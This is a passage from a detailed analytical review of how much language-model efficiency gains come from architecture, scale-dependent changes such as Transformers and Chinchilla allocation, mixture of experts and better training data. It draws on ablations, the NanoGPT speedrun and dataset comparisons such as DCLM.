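The more serious problem is that the two numbers being divided refer to different amounts of compute. The ablations compare models at about 10^15 FLOP, while Gundlach and colleagues put a 2023 training budget at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly ten million times more. They attribute most of the remainder to gains that grow with scale, above all the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. At full scale, they account for 6,930x in their abstract for the 2026 ICML conference but 3,360x in the current paper. The small-scale total is below 100x in both.

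### Speed contests on GPT-2

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, provides the best evidence that many small changes can add up to a large gain. In early 2024, Andrej Karpathy published code for training the smallest GPT-2 design, which has 124 million parameters. The code took the equivalent of 45 minutes on eight Nvidia H100 chips to reach a loss of 3.28. Volunteers have competed to reach the same loss on the same data in less time. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, they had cut the time to 3 minutes by January 2025.

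METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, counted 77 records by 36 contributors up to March 2026. It later counted 82 steps with a combined speedup of 33x, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become ...*. That is an average of about 4.4% per step, well below the smallest gain in the table of hypothetical changes at the start. According to a post listed on the aggregator Backlist, the record was 77.34 seconds in June 2026, 35 times faster than the original code.

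Progress has slowed from a 15-fold speedup in the first eight months or so to a 2.3-fold speedup in the next seventeen. METR estimates that contributors spent roughly 16 hours for each 1% of speedup, mostly on ideas that failed. At that rate, another doubling would take about 70 improvements of 1% each and 1,100 hours, around half a year's work for one person. METR stresses that the estimate is very uncertain, and each test costs far more on a large model. Still, a company with hundreds of researchers could look for many gains of this size.

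Some of the speedup comes from engineering for particular hardware. Contributors wrote custom 8-bit arithmetic for the chips, and one gained 9% by installing a newer version of the software library PyTorch. But most of the speedup seems to come from using less computation. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (2026) estimates the FLOP used for each record and finds that they fell almost in proportion to the training time. The two diverge more in the contest's other track, which uses a 350-million-parameter model.

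In another part of the contest, entrants compete to use the fewest training steps, so faster code does not help. They may change only the optimizer, the schedules, the starting values and some other settings. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two AI agents that made about 10,000 training runs under these rules. Their best result took 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990.

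The contest weakens the argument's third premise, that the known changes fall well short of the total. Gundlach and colleagues tested a handful of well-known changes, whereas contest entrants keep anything that helps. Many of the later improvements are described only in the contest's code repository, so a list compiled from research papers would miss them. But the contest began after the period covered by the 22,000-fold estimate, and some of its gains come from updating an old design with changes that were already standard elsewhere, such as rotary encoding. The contest shows that dozens of small gains can compound, but it does not account for the missing factor of 290.

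It is also uncertain how much of the 33x would carry over to a large model. METR warns that what helps at 124 million parameters may differ from what matters above 100 billion. The clearest example of a change that did carry over is Muon, an optimizer introduced in the third record. Developers have since used it in the large Chinese models GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2, according to *Evidence on AI R&D progress from NanoGPT*, a summary of METR's analysis.

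Karpathy's own project, nanochat, adopted many of the contest's improvements. In a note reproduced by Willison (2026), he says that it beats GPT-2's score on a set of 22 benchmarks with about $73 of training, whereas training GPT-2 cost roughly $43,000 in 2019. Nanochat's rules require improvements to work across models of different depths, which guards against tricks that suit only one size. Nobody has published a test that adds all the contest's changes to a very large model.

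### Byrnes's case for slow progress in the core algorithm

Byrnes uses the ablations to argue that the core of the technology has improved slowly. He sorts progress into five categories:

- Changes to the core learning algorithm, such as architecture, tokenizer and optimizer.
- Methods that make long inputs practical, mostly by reducing the memory that attention needs.
- Optimizations for a particular set of chips and a particular model size.
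- Better data, including text written by stronger models.
- Changes with no sensible efficiency figure, such as training on human feedback.

His limit of 10x since 2018 applies only to the first category. He allows 2x to 3x for mixture of experts, less than 1.5x combined for five of the changes covered by Gundlach and colleagues, and another 2x for methods they did not consider. The product of these is at most about 9x. A 10x gain since 2018 is roughly 30% a year, far below the headline rates.

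He thinks the statistical estimates are higher because they count one old discovery repeatedly. Suppose the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM is ten times larger at 2025 scale than at 2018 scale. If developers had adopted Transformers in 2018 and only enlarged them since, the estimates would still include a further 10x of software progress. A commenter objected that the data contain many post-2018 models at different levels of compute, so the fit should find no progress if later models were no better than earlier ones with the same compute. That is right in principle, but the commenter concedes that time and compute rise together so closely that the results are very noisy.

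For the third category, Byrnes argues that optimization has a ceiling, because a chip cannot run at more than 100% of its theoretical speed. Another commenter's figures support him, with large training runs reaching 30% of the theoretical maximum in 2019, 46% in 2022 and about 40% in 2024. Engineers have worked hard to keep efficiency from falling as clusters grow, but they have not raised it every year.

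The replies challenge Byrnes most strongly on his first category. One commenter listed more than a dozen techniques from recent DeepSeek and Kimi models that the ablations did not cover, and estimated the contribution of Muon alone at about 2x. Gundlach answered that his team's paper stops in the first half of 2023 because it was meant to explain an estimate for that period. This answers the objection to the paper, but not to Byrnes's claim, which extends to the present. Byrnes added some of the listed techniques to a revised version of his post and also raised his figure from 3–5x to 10x. But if the FLOP estimates for the speed contest are right, most of its 33x gain belongs in his first category, at least for that one small model.

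The same commenter pointed to Gopher, a 2021 model from DeepMind, which matched two model families from 2023 on a common-sense benchmark with about a tenth of the compute. Nothing in Gopher's published design obviously explains the difference. Byrnes replied that Gopher had trained on about 20 times as much text from books. The difference could come from better data or unpublished methods, and this comparison isn't enough to tell which.

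Byrnes also checked his categories against nanochat's 600-fold fall in cost. He suggests 6x from cheaper hardware, 5x from the learning algorithm, 2.5x from optimizations and 8x from data, which multiply to 600. The hardware figure follows a published price trend, but he chose the other three to fit the total, so they show only that his account is possible. A different split would fit equally well. For example, if the contest's full 33x carried over to nanochat, data would account for only about 3x.

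### Limits of small ablations

Tests on small models can overstate or understate the benefit of a change. In the Chicago experiments, when the model roughly doubled in size, the combined gain from three changes fell by about half, and sparse attention, which relates each word to only some of the earlier words, went from clearly harmful (0.52x) to roughly neutral (0.96x). Gundlach and colleagues also trained on passages of only 128 word fragments, roughly a paragraph, which is too short to detect any benefit from methods for handling long documents. They expect the value of rotary encoding to depend on passage length.

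Imperfect tuning is another source of error, and it can be large. Following a well-regarded 2017 recipe, the researchers first trained a small LSTM with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. The loss was 6.5 with dropout and 5.9 without it. On their fitted LSTM curve, that difference equals the effect of about 8 times the compute, as much as the entire measured gain from the LSTM to the modern Transformer. They used the better setting, so their baseline is stronger than the 2017 recipe would have been on the same data. If a similar flaw remained in any of the older versions, the true gain from modern components would be smaller than measured and the remainder larger.

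Ablations also cannot test a method that its developer has kept secret. The remainder of 290 at small scale is therefore compatible with Amodei's claim that companies regularly find new multipliers. It isn't evidence for the claim, because the same remainder would appear if some gains depended on scale or if the total were overestimated.

Some valuable changes save no FLOP. RMSNorm and better learning-rate schedules make training less likely to fail, but an ablation that compares only successful runs does not measure this benefit. FlashAttention cut the training time of the larger Chicago model from 484 minutes to 320 without reducing the number of steps. A developer with a fixed number of chips and a deadline could use the time saved to run more steps and release a better model, but the accounting counts those extra steps as more training compute. FlashAttention can therefore widen the performance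 gap between two models, but it cannot explain any of the remainder.

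## Experiments across levels of compute

An improvement that barely helps a small model can help a large one a great deal. If this was true of the main changes of the past decade, ablations at 10^15 FLOP understate their effect, which would account for much of the factor of 290 even if no change was overlooked. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training old and new designs at a range of sizes and comparing how quickly each improved as compute grew.

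### How a gain can grow with compute

Take an old and a new method whose losses each follow a power law with the same floor E:

old: loss = E + A_old × C^(−α_old)
new: loss = E + A_new × C^(−α_new)

On logarithmic axes, reducible loss plotted against compute is a straight line, and the exponent α sets its slope. A new method can lower the line, make it steeper, or both.

The compute-equivalent gain comes from setting the two losses equal and solving for the compute the old method would need. If the new model used compute C, the old method needs f(C) × C, where

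f(C) = (A_old / A_new)^(1/α_old) × C^(α_new/α_old − 1)

With equal exponents, the power of C is zero. The lines are parallel and the gain is the same at every budget. With a larger exponent for the new method, the lines spread apart and the gain grows for as long as compute does. (C here is the newer model's compute, because that is the training run somebody actually paid for. The definition given earlier uses the older method's compute, which gives the same ratio under a different label.)

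### LSTMs and Transformers at several sizes

An LSTM reads text one word at a time and stores what it has read in a memory of fixed size, while a Transformer can look back at the earlier words directly. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million parameters, and Retro and modern Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million. All the models learned from the same filtered web text with the same tokenizer. Each was trained on 40 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, twice as many as in the ablations, so that no run would stop before its most efficient point. They then fitted a curve to the lowest loss reached at each level of compute.

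The best learning rate changes with model size, so a poor choice at one end of the size range could distort the slope of the whole curve. The researchers therefore tried eight learning rates at each of eleven sizes in short trial runs, separately for each design, and used the results to set the rate for the full runs.

The modern Transformer's exponent is 0.093 and the LSTM's is 0.067. The LSTM needs 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. A model typically assigns the correct next fragment a probability of about 1 in 200 at a loss of 5.3 and about 1 in 80 at 4.4.

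Putting the fitted values into the formula gives f(C) ≈ 9.4 × 10^(−6) × C^0.39:

| Compute used by the modern Transformer (FLOP) | Gain over an LSTM |
|---|---|
| 10^15 | 6x |
| 10^17 | 37x |
| 10^19 | 220x |
| 10^21 | 1,300x |
| 10^23 | 7,900x |

Each hundredfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about six. The two lines cross near 10^13 FLOP. If they hold that far down, a researcher with less compute than that would have found the Transformer worse than the LSTM and dropped it. Only the top rows are close to the scale of any model the team trained. The paper also rounds its exponents, and rounding in the LSTM's exponent alone means the gain in the bottom row could be anywhere from 5,000x to 13,000x.

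Even the 29x figure seems to rely on extrapolation. The modern Transformer reaches a loss of 4.4 at about 3 × 10^16 FLOP, so at 29x an LSTM would need around 10^18 FLOP to match it. By the usual estimate of 6 × parameters × tokens, the largest LSTM in the study used about a tenth of that.

The two Transformers, by contrast, improve at nearly the same rate. The Retro Transformer's exponent is 0.089 and the modern one's is 0.093, and the researchers treat the gain from the newer components as constant. Replacing the AdamW optimizer with the older SGD also barely changed the slope, although it made training less stable. Most changes to the Transformer after 2017 therefore seem to have lowered the line slightly without making it steeper.

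Even a difference of 0.004 would double the gain from the modern components, from 1.33x to roughly 2.7x, over the seven orders of magnitude of compute between the ablations and a 2023 training run.

The Transformer result has some outside support, since another group using the same tokenizer found exponents between 0.092 and 0.106. The LSTM result has much less support. Gundlach and colleagues checked that a second layer made their LSTMs worse, but they found very little published work on how LSTMs scale. They note that the field took years to learn how to scale Transformers properly, and that better settings might improve the LSTM's slope too. Settings also mattered for SGD, which researchers long believed was inherently bad for training Transformers, until a 2025 study found settings that nearly closed the gap with Adam.

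### The move from Kaplan to Chinchilla

The other large scale-dependent gain came from a change in how developers divide a compute budget. The same budget can train a large model on little text or a small one on a lot. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any increase in compute (C) into a larger model, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and text as C^0.27. In 2022, a DeepMind team led by Jordan Hoffmann found that parameters and text should grow at about the same rate, and trained a model called Chinchilla on that basis. According to later work, Kaplan's team got the split wrong because their models were small, they left some parameters out of the count, and they used the same warm-up period for every run.

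Gundlach and colleagues calculated the value of this correction without training anything. They assumed that DeepMind's fitted equation for loss was right and worked out how much a developer would lose by following Kaplan's advice. For a 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their formulas give:

| Allocation | Parameters | Word fragments | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan | 50 billion | 43 billion | 0.53 |
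| Chinchilla | 5.8 billion | 370 billion | 0.43 |

The better balance cuts reducible loss by 18%, as much as using 3.7 times the compute would. This is within the range of 2x to 4x that Ho and colleagues calculated for the largest models in their 2024 study.

The gain from switching away from Kaplan's rule depends on scale, but not because of a steeper scaling line. The two allocations perform almost equally well at 10^19 FLOP. The gain is 1.8x at 10^21 and about 7x at 10^23, because Kaplan's rule trains the model on too little text, and the shortfall worsens as the budget grows. Below 10^19 FLOP, Kaplan's rule also does worse, because it makes the model too small. An ablation run only near 10^19 FLOP could easily have missed the effect.

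### The 3,360-fold reconstruction

With both curves extended to the 2023 budget, Gundlach and colleagues rebuild the historical gain from three factors:

- 352x from replacing the LSTM with a Retro Transformer that still follows Kaplan's allocation.
- 3.7x from moving to Chinchilla's allocation.
- 2.6x from everything else, which is mainly the modern Transformer components and the 2x borrowed for mixture of experts.

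Multiplied together, the factors give about 3,360x, or roughly 2.1x a year over eleven years. The two largest account for 88% of this on a logarithmic scale. Dividing the 22,000-fold total by 3,360 gives the remaining factor of 6.5.

On this account, the ablations showed so little because the important changes were two large ones, rather than many small ones, and their value grew with the compute budget, so they had to be measured at scale. The product also leaves out some obvious improvements. The small-scale tally included borrowed estimates of 3x for better data and 1.6x for tokenizers, and if both held at full scale, the remainder would fall from 6.5 to 1.4. Allowing for the slight difference in slope between the two Transformers would, on its own, reduce the remainder from 6.5 to about 3. Either adjustment is small next to the uncertainty in the 22,000-fold total.

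The reconstruction's weakness is that it extrapolates from experiments whose largest model had 29 million parameters to training runs about 100,000 times the size of the largest LSTM run. In the Epoch AI review, Ho calls this "heroically extrapolating" and notes that whether a gain depends on scale might itself depend on scale. Taken literally, the 3,360x gain means that an LSTM could have matched a well-trained 2023 Transformer with about 4 × 10^25 FLOP. No experiment comes near that much compute. If the LSTM's loss stopped falling before reaching the required level, no amount of compute would be enough, and the gain would have no finite value.

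The estimate depends heavily on the scaling exponents. In a sensitivity analysis, the researchers changed the difference between the LSTM's and the Transformer's exponents by 25% in each direction, while keeping the curves fixed to the losses measured at 10^16 FLOP. The combined gain from the known changes then ranged from 485x to 35,860x. At the low end, a factor of 45 is left unexplained, while at the high end the known changes more than explain the 22,000-fold total. When the researchers changed the exponent without fixing the curve to a measured point, the range widened to between 17x and 2.16 million. That test is too harsh, because it also changes the predicted losses in the region where they had measurements. The assumed floor, E, mattered much less.

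A 25% change is far larger than the statistical error in the fits, which is at most 0.001 on any exponent. But that error only reflects how well a line fits the points, not whether the LSTM was badly tuned. The researchers expect tuning and the choice of dataset to be larger sources of error. The two main contributors are more certain than the total size of the measured gain, because the switch to Transformers and the change of allocation account for most of it in every version of the analysis.

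Ho also writes in the Epoch AI review that he sees no clean way to compare this total with the older estimates. Those estimates ignore scale dependence, so they measure something slightly different. The figure of 6.5 is therefore a rough indication that the two accounts are compatible, but a poor measure of how much software progress is still unexplained.

### The choice of reference model

When the gains from software improvements depend on scale, the rate of software progress depends on which older model a researcher uses for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of modern Transformers with mixture of experts. The models include no new inventions and differ only in training compute, which increases in line with the historical growth of the largest training runs. If the baseline is an LSTM, software appears to improve by 63% a year, but if it is a Transformer without mixture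 of experts, the gain stays at 2x and software appears not to improve at all.

This is because effective compute, C × f(C), grows at different rates depending on the baseline model. Measured against an LSTM, it grows in proportion to C^1.39, so ten times the training compute counts as 24 times the effective compute. Measured against another modern Transformer, ten times the training compute is ten times the effective compute. The choice of baseline doesn't change the performance gap between any two of the models, only how much of that gap is attributed to compute and how much to software.

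This is one reason compute and software are hard to separate. Training compute at the frontier has grown about 4.2-fold a year, so a single old invention whose benefit rises steeply enough with compute would look like steady software progress when measured against a baseline that predates it. The statistical studies mostly assume that a gain is worth the same at every compute budget, so part of their date effect could come from old inventions becoming more valuable as compute grows, though it is unclear how much.

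James Tillman, in Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, calculates how much efficiency would have improved without growth in compute. Forethought is a research organization that studies the effects of advanced AI. He uses figures from the first version of the paper by Gundlach and colleagues, which put the efficiency gain over an LSTM between 2017 and 2025 at 21,400x. If compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP, the gain would have been 155x. Efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7, and nearly all of the progress would still have come from the single switch to Transformers.

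### Are mixture-of-experts gains understated?

The reconstruction counts mixture of experts as a 2x gain at every scale. This technique adds blocks of parameters ("experts") that stay idle for most words, so a model can store more without doing more arithmetic per word. Several later studies suggest that the gain is larger than 2x, and some find that it grows with scale.

Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, trained models with 0% to 98% of their experts inactive for any given word, at fixed budgets from 3 × 10^19 to 10^21 FLOP. At every budget, models with a larger inactive share could reach a lower loss. An informal reading of their curves suggests a gain of about 3x with one expert in eight active and 6x with one in thirty-two. To get the full benefit, developers have to shrink the active part of the model and train it on more text. Comparisons that give both designs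 the same amount of text per active parameter therefore tend to understate the gain.

Abnar and colleagues saw no significant change in the benefit as compute budgets rose, but they measured the benefit in loss. Loss falls more slowly at larger budgets, so the same reduction in loss is equivalent to somewhat more compute there. The benefit could therefore still grow with budget when measured in compute.

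*Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues, 2024) found that the efficiency gap between mixture-of-experts models and ordinary Transformers widens with model size and training budget. Forethought takes a figure of 20x at 10^20 FLOP from these results. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) fits a scaling law that predicts a gain of more than 7x at 10^22 FLOP for a design with about 3% of its experts active for each token. The paper tests this with a model that has 0.85 billion active parameters out of 17.5 billion. Trained on the same trillion tokens, it slightly outperformed an ordinary model with 6.1 billion parameters, which used about seven times as much compute. This is good evidence for the size of the gain at one budget, but a single pair of models can't show that the gain grows with compute.

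Other evidence points the other way. A theoretical analysis, *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), derives the same exponents as for ordinary networks when size is counted in active parameters, and identifies conditions under which extra experts mainly shift the line without changing its slope. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) cites a 2022 study in which the benefit of routing words to experts shrank as models grew. The studies use different designs, which may explain some of the disagreement. Recent designs probably gain well over 2x, but how that gain depends on scale is unsettled.

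Replacing 2x with 7x would raise the reconstruction to nearly 12,000x and cut the remainder to 1.9x. With 20x, the known changes would exceed the 22,000x total. But the better designs mostly appeared after 2023, as Gundlach and colleagues point out, so they can't explain progress up to that year, though they matter more for models released since.

### What carries over to successive generations

Successive models from one developer are nearly always both Transformers, so the 352x gain over the LSTM applies to both and cancels out when they are compared, as does any lasting advantage the company has. Chinchilla's correction could widen the gap only between the first model to adopt it and that model's predecessor. If the design stays the same and compute triples, the performance gap comes from compute alone, and a software gain appears only when both models are measured against an LSTM.

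Scale dependence can therefore explain a software gain between generations only where the newer model has adopted something new, such as a better mixture of experts. Reinforcement learning may be another case, because a model too weak to succeed even occasionally has no successes to learn from. Forethought considers it rather likely that such training improves strongly with scale, but finds no conclusive evidence. Ho suggests in the Epoch AI review that reasoning training would probably have done little for a model like GPT-2. He also notes that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Scale-dependent gains increase only when compute grows, so he thinks better data is a more plausible explanation for that year's improvement.

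Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that scale dependence distorts recent estimates of software progress only slightly. The "explosion" in his title is a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. To judge whether this could happen, he needs to know how fast software would improve if compute stopped growing. That requires knowing how much the measured rate was inflated by past growth in compute.

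He gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. It calculates from the scaling curve for its 2025 methods that those methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the newer model, a gain of 3.3x. To remove the effect of the extra compute, the company trains a smaller model with its 2026 methods and only 10^25 FLOP. The 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that one, a gain of 2.5x. Growth in compute therefore raised the estimate from 2.5x to 3.3x, which is noticeable but far smaller than the difference between 155x and 21,400x.

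The LSTM experiments give some support to this, even though they involve a much bigger design change than most developers make in a year. On the fitted curves, tripling compute multiplies the Transformer's gain over the LSTM by only 1.5, whereas a thousandfold increase multiplies it by 15. The inflation grows with the increase in compute since the reference model, so there is little of it between one release and the next. Davidson's conclusion depends on his guess that AI companies compare each model with a recent predecessor, and he asks them to publish the measurements that would settle the matter. His argument does not rule out large inflation in the estimates of outside researchers who pool a decade of models.

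His reply also concerns only the estimated total. The unexplained remainder depends just as much on the values given to the individual changes, which can be badly wrong even between adjacent releases. In another of Davidson's invented examples, mixture of experts gives a gain of 1.1x at 10^20 FLOP and 4x at 10^25. An outsider who tested it at the smaller budget and compared the result with the 4x gain at full scale would find an unexplained factor of 3.6, even though mixture of experts accounted for the whole gain. The error comes from the difference in compute between the test and the real training run, so it can be large even if the two releases used the same compute.

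Small-scale experiments can also overstate the gain from a change. The Epoch AI review quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many changes "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Anyone who credited those changes with their small-scale gains would underestimate how much of the total remains unexplained.

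## Experiments that separate data from model design

Gundlach and colleagues trained all their models on the same text, so their experiments could not have detected a benefit from better data. They did not vary the data because loss is a poor way to compare datasets.

### Why loss is a poor judge of datasets

Suppose one model learns from raw web pages and another from textbooks. If a researcher tests each on unseen text from its own source, the two tests will differ in difficulty. Web pages repeat many menus and legal notices, which are easy to predict, so a model can reach a low loss on them without learning much. If the researcher tests both models on the same text instead, the result depends partly on which training set that text resembles.

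*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) reduced this problem by averaging the loss over more than a dozen kinds of English text. Even so, the loss rose when words common in the test text were rare in a training set, and no training set covered all of those words. Of the datasets, raw web text came closest to the word frequencies of the tests but didn't produce the best models, so resemblance to the test text was not the only thing that mattered.

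The statistical studies have a different problem. In the 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues, better text counts as software progress. Ho reports in the Epoch AI review that most of the estimated gain came from models needing less data rather than fewer parameters. That would be expected if the text had improved, but he calls it weak evidence because small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reversed the result.

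### Seven recipes and seven datasets

Patel and Han avoided this problem by scoring models on benchmarks. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one openly published model recipe and one public dataset, then trained the recipes on datasets from other years as well as their own. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the datasets from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. OpenWebText contains about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. UltraFineWeb draws on a far larger part of the web, and its makers trained a classifier to select the pages most likely to improve a model.

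The experiment used five compute budgets, from 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP. At each budget, Patel and Han tried several model sizes and used loss to find the best one for each combination of recipe and dataset. Loss works here because the models compared were all trained on the same dataset. They then scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple choice. All runs used the same tokenizer and passage length. Each point on the scaling curves averages at least three runs, but the full grid of 49 combinations, at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP, has only one run per combination.

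The gain is the older version's compute budget divided by the smallest amount of compute with which the newer version reached the same score. At 10^19 FLOP, the gain was 12.0x for data and 3.7x for model recipes. The data gain means that the newest dataset needed about 8 × 10^17 FLOP to reach the score that took 10^19 FLOP with the oldest.

Newer datasets were not always better. The Pile, which combines 22 sources including medical papers, legal opinions and patents, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han think that such text helps little with the everyday English questions in OLMES, and that the Pile's greater size would give it the advantage in large enough runs. They warn that the gains depend heavily on which recipe and dataset represent each year.

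### The combined gain is 15x, not 44x

If the two gains were independent, they would multiply to 44x. But when Patel and Han compared the 2019 recipe on 2019 data directly with the 2025 recipe on 2025 data, they found a gain of 1.57x a year, or about 15x over the six years. One standard deviation either way gives a range from 11x to 20x.

They nevertheless describe the two kinds of improvement as mostly independent, because adding a fixed number of points for each recipe and each dataset accounts for 88% of the variation in scores across the grid. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the smaller combined gain, since equal increases in score can correspond to different multiples of compute.

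The difference between 44x and 15x affects how much credit data should get. If both separate gains were measured from the 2019 starting point, changing the data first contributes 12x and leaves only 1.25x for the recipe. Changing the recipe first contributes 3.7x and leaves about 4x for data. On a logarithmic scale, data accounts for about nine-tenths of the combined gain in the first case and just over half in the second.

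Even 44x is far below the 729x that six years at the earlier estimate of 3x a year would give, and the directly measured 15x is lower by a factor of almost 50. The disagreement is less clear than these figures suggest. The Epoch AI review gives an updated 95% interval for the 3x estimate of 1.5x to 64x a year, and 1.5x a year compounds to only 11x over six years. Patel and Han also expect their own figure to be too low, because some improvements help only in larger models or on longer passages, and because they didn't test better tokenizers. The two estimates also use different measures, loss for the 3x and benchmark scores for the 15x.

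### Would data matter as much in a large model?

The largest budget in the experiment is about 1,300 times smaller than that of the 2023 training run Gundlach and colleagues used for their reconstruction. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters less in large models. A small model can store only so much, so useless text crowds out useful text, whereas a large model has room for both. Strict filtering also leaves less text, and developers now train on far more text than the compute-optimal amount to get models that are small and cheap to run. They would have to repeat a heavily filtered dataset dozens of times, which works less well than using a larger dataset of lower average quality.

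But the experiment may also understate the value of newer data for large models. By the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10^19 FLOP uses about 6 billion tokens, so even OpenWebText, with 9 billion, is large enough to avoid repeating data. By the same rule, a run with the 2023 budget would use about 210 billion tokens, or about 23 passes through OpenWebText. The 12x gain therefore reflects the quality of the newer data but almost none of the benefit of its larger size.

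The 3.7x for model recipes could be too low for a different reason. Patel and Han think the main value of model research has been to make large training runs possible. As models grow, training can become unstable, chips run out of memory, and communication between chips slows training. Many improvements address these problems, so they bring little benefit in a run small enough for the 2019 recipe to complete without trouble.

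The error bars also understate the uncertainty in the recipe gain, because Patel and Han tuned little besides the peak learning rate. Both gains would probably have been different on other benchmarks. Different training text would help on a programming test, for example.

### The same recipe on different data

In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) compared datasets at up to 1,000 times the compute of Patel and Han's largest runs. Their project, DCLM, provides 240 trillion tokens of text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Participants select a training set from this pool or mix in text from elsewhere, then train a model with a fixed recipe at one of five scales. The main score, CORE, averages results on 22 tasks and runs from 0 for random guessing to 100 for perfect answers.

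These are the results for models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained with 5.7 × 10^21 FLOP:

| Training data | CORE score |
|---|---|
| C4 | 34.2 |
| Dolma | 35.0 |
| RedPajama | 35.3 |
| RefinedWeb | 36.9 |
| RefinedWeb-style text, best 10% chosen by a classifier | 41.0 |

The four established datasets differ by only 2.7 points on CORE. When the team doubled the amount of training text from their finished dataset, which also doubled the compute, CORE rose by 4.8 points. Choosing the best of the older datasets over the worst therefore raised the score less than doubling the compute did. Gundlach and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the study, putting most of the older web datasets within a factor of 3 of each other in compute and citing a 10x gain for DCLM's own dataset.

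The best classifier was a simple one based on words and word pairs. The team trained it to recognize text resembling either instructions with answers or popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in plain language. When they instead used Wikipedia, books and similar sources as the examples of good text, CORE was at least 3.5 points lower.

Some of the other improvements were mundane. For example, using a better program to extract text from web pages raised a 1.4-billion-parameter model's CORE score from 20.7 to at least 24.1. A list of architecture improvements would not include this change, so it can omit a large part of what developers do to improve a model. Data preparation also involves many separate steps, so "better data" may itself consist of many small changes.

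A filter that favors questions and answers might just prepare a model for tests in that format. Leaked test questions don't seem to explain the improvement, at least on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects. The score rose from 51.8% to 52.7% after the team removed the text that overlapped with the test. But that check can't measure how much of the improvement comes from familiarity with the style of the questions.

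The dataset rankings mostly held as models grew. Results for models with 412 million parameters had a correlation of 0.84 with results for models with 6.9 billion, and the correlation rose to 0.98 for models with 2.8 billion. This gives some support to small experiments like Patel and Han's, although a stable ranking isn't enough to determine whether the gain in compute shrinks or grows with scale.

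DCLM's best-known result is that its 7-billion-parameter model performed about as well as Meta's Llama 3 8B with 6.6 times less compute. The two scored 57.1 and 57.6 on CORE. This comparison measures data quality less reliably than the controlled ones because the training recipes also differed. Meta trained its model on 15 trillion tokens, nearly six times as many as DCLM's model, and additional text improves a model of that size less and less, so part of the compute saving came from stopping training earlier.

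### Is most algorithmic progress data progress?

Forecasters usually divide AI progress into compute and algorithms. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge argues that they should count data separately because it accounts for much of the progress they attribute to algorithms. He compares the improvement in models to the Flynn effect, the rise in average IQ scores across human generations. Developers have replaced random web pages with text aimed at the skills that benchmarks measure. He thinks Llama 2 would probably still beat the much newer Qwen3 on obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody tests for that. If so, some of the performance gap between models reflects a change in what they were trained to do, and the newer model may be no better at learning.

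In 2025, Millidge proposed training old and new recipes on old and new data at the same compute budget. He said he would bet heavily that the data mattered more than the recipes. Patel and Han have since run a small version of this experiment, and their results support him. However, the experiment does not test his explanation of the most recent models, because it mostly used datasets selected from the public web and did not include examples commissioned from experts or text written by other models, which are central to his account.

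Patel makes a less direct argument in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that data must be driving most of the progress. He cites an estimate that open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. Competitors can collect a model's answers through its public interface, but they can't see its architecture or training settings in the same way. If most of the progress came from those, he reasons, followers would take longer to catch up. The argument is suggestive at best, since followers can also learn from published research.

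A forum post sharing *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* originally cited the study by Gundlach and colleagues as further evidence for Millidge's view. A commenter pointed out that the study explains most of the historical gain without data, so over eleven years data could have contributed at most the unexplained remainder, then estimated at about 3x.

Alex Fogelson, a co-author of the study, replied that the team had claimed neither that data fills the remainder nor that it explains improvements in capability more generally. Their calculation uses loss, and the relationship between loss and performance on real tasks is poorly understood. He thinks many specific innovations have led to many specific improvements, which are hard to add up in a single unit. The post's author then corrected it.

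Better data is a more plausible explanation for the remainder when the total comes from benchmark scores, as in the estimates of 6x a year and above, than when it comes from loss. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes says that better data almost certainly improves the best models, since companies spend billions of dollars a year on material from human experts. But he expects the improvement to appear in benchmarks and practical uses rather than in loss. The 22,000-fold total comes from loss, so data is a weaker candidate for the 6.5x left over from it. DCLM's dataset also came out in 2024, too late to have contributed to that total, which ends in 2023.

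### Text written by models

Synthetic data, which is text that a model has generated for use in training, makes data and algorithms harder to tell apart. Byrnes counts it as data, but a reply to him titled *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* lists rephrasing of training text by a language model among the algorithms behind recent DeepSeek and Kimi models. According to the reply, rephrasing works better than training on the same text several times. Researchers who agree on the facts can therefore disagree about how much progress is due to data.

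Kang and colleagues tested synthetic data in more than 1,000 training runs, with models of up to 3 billion parameters and up to 200 billion tokens of text. They had a 7-billion-parameter model rewrite web pages, either in clear, encyclopedia-like prose or as questions and answers. In a separate set of runs, it wrote new textbook chapters. They trained models on the synthetic text alone, raw web text alone, and mixtures of the two.

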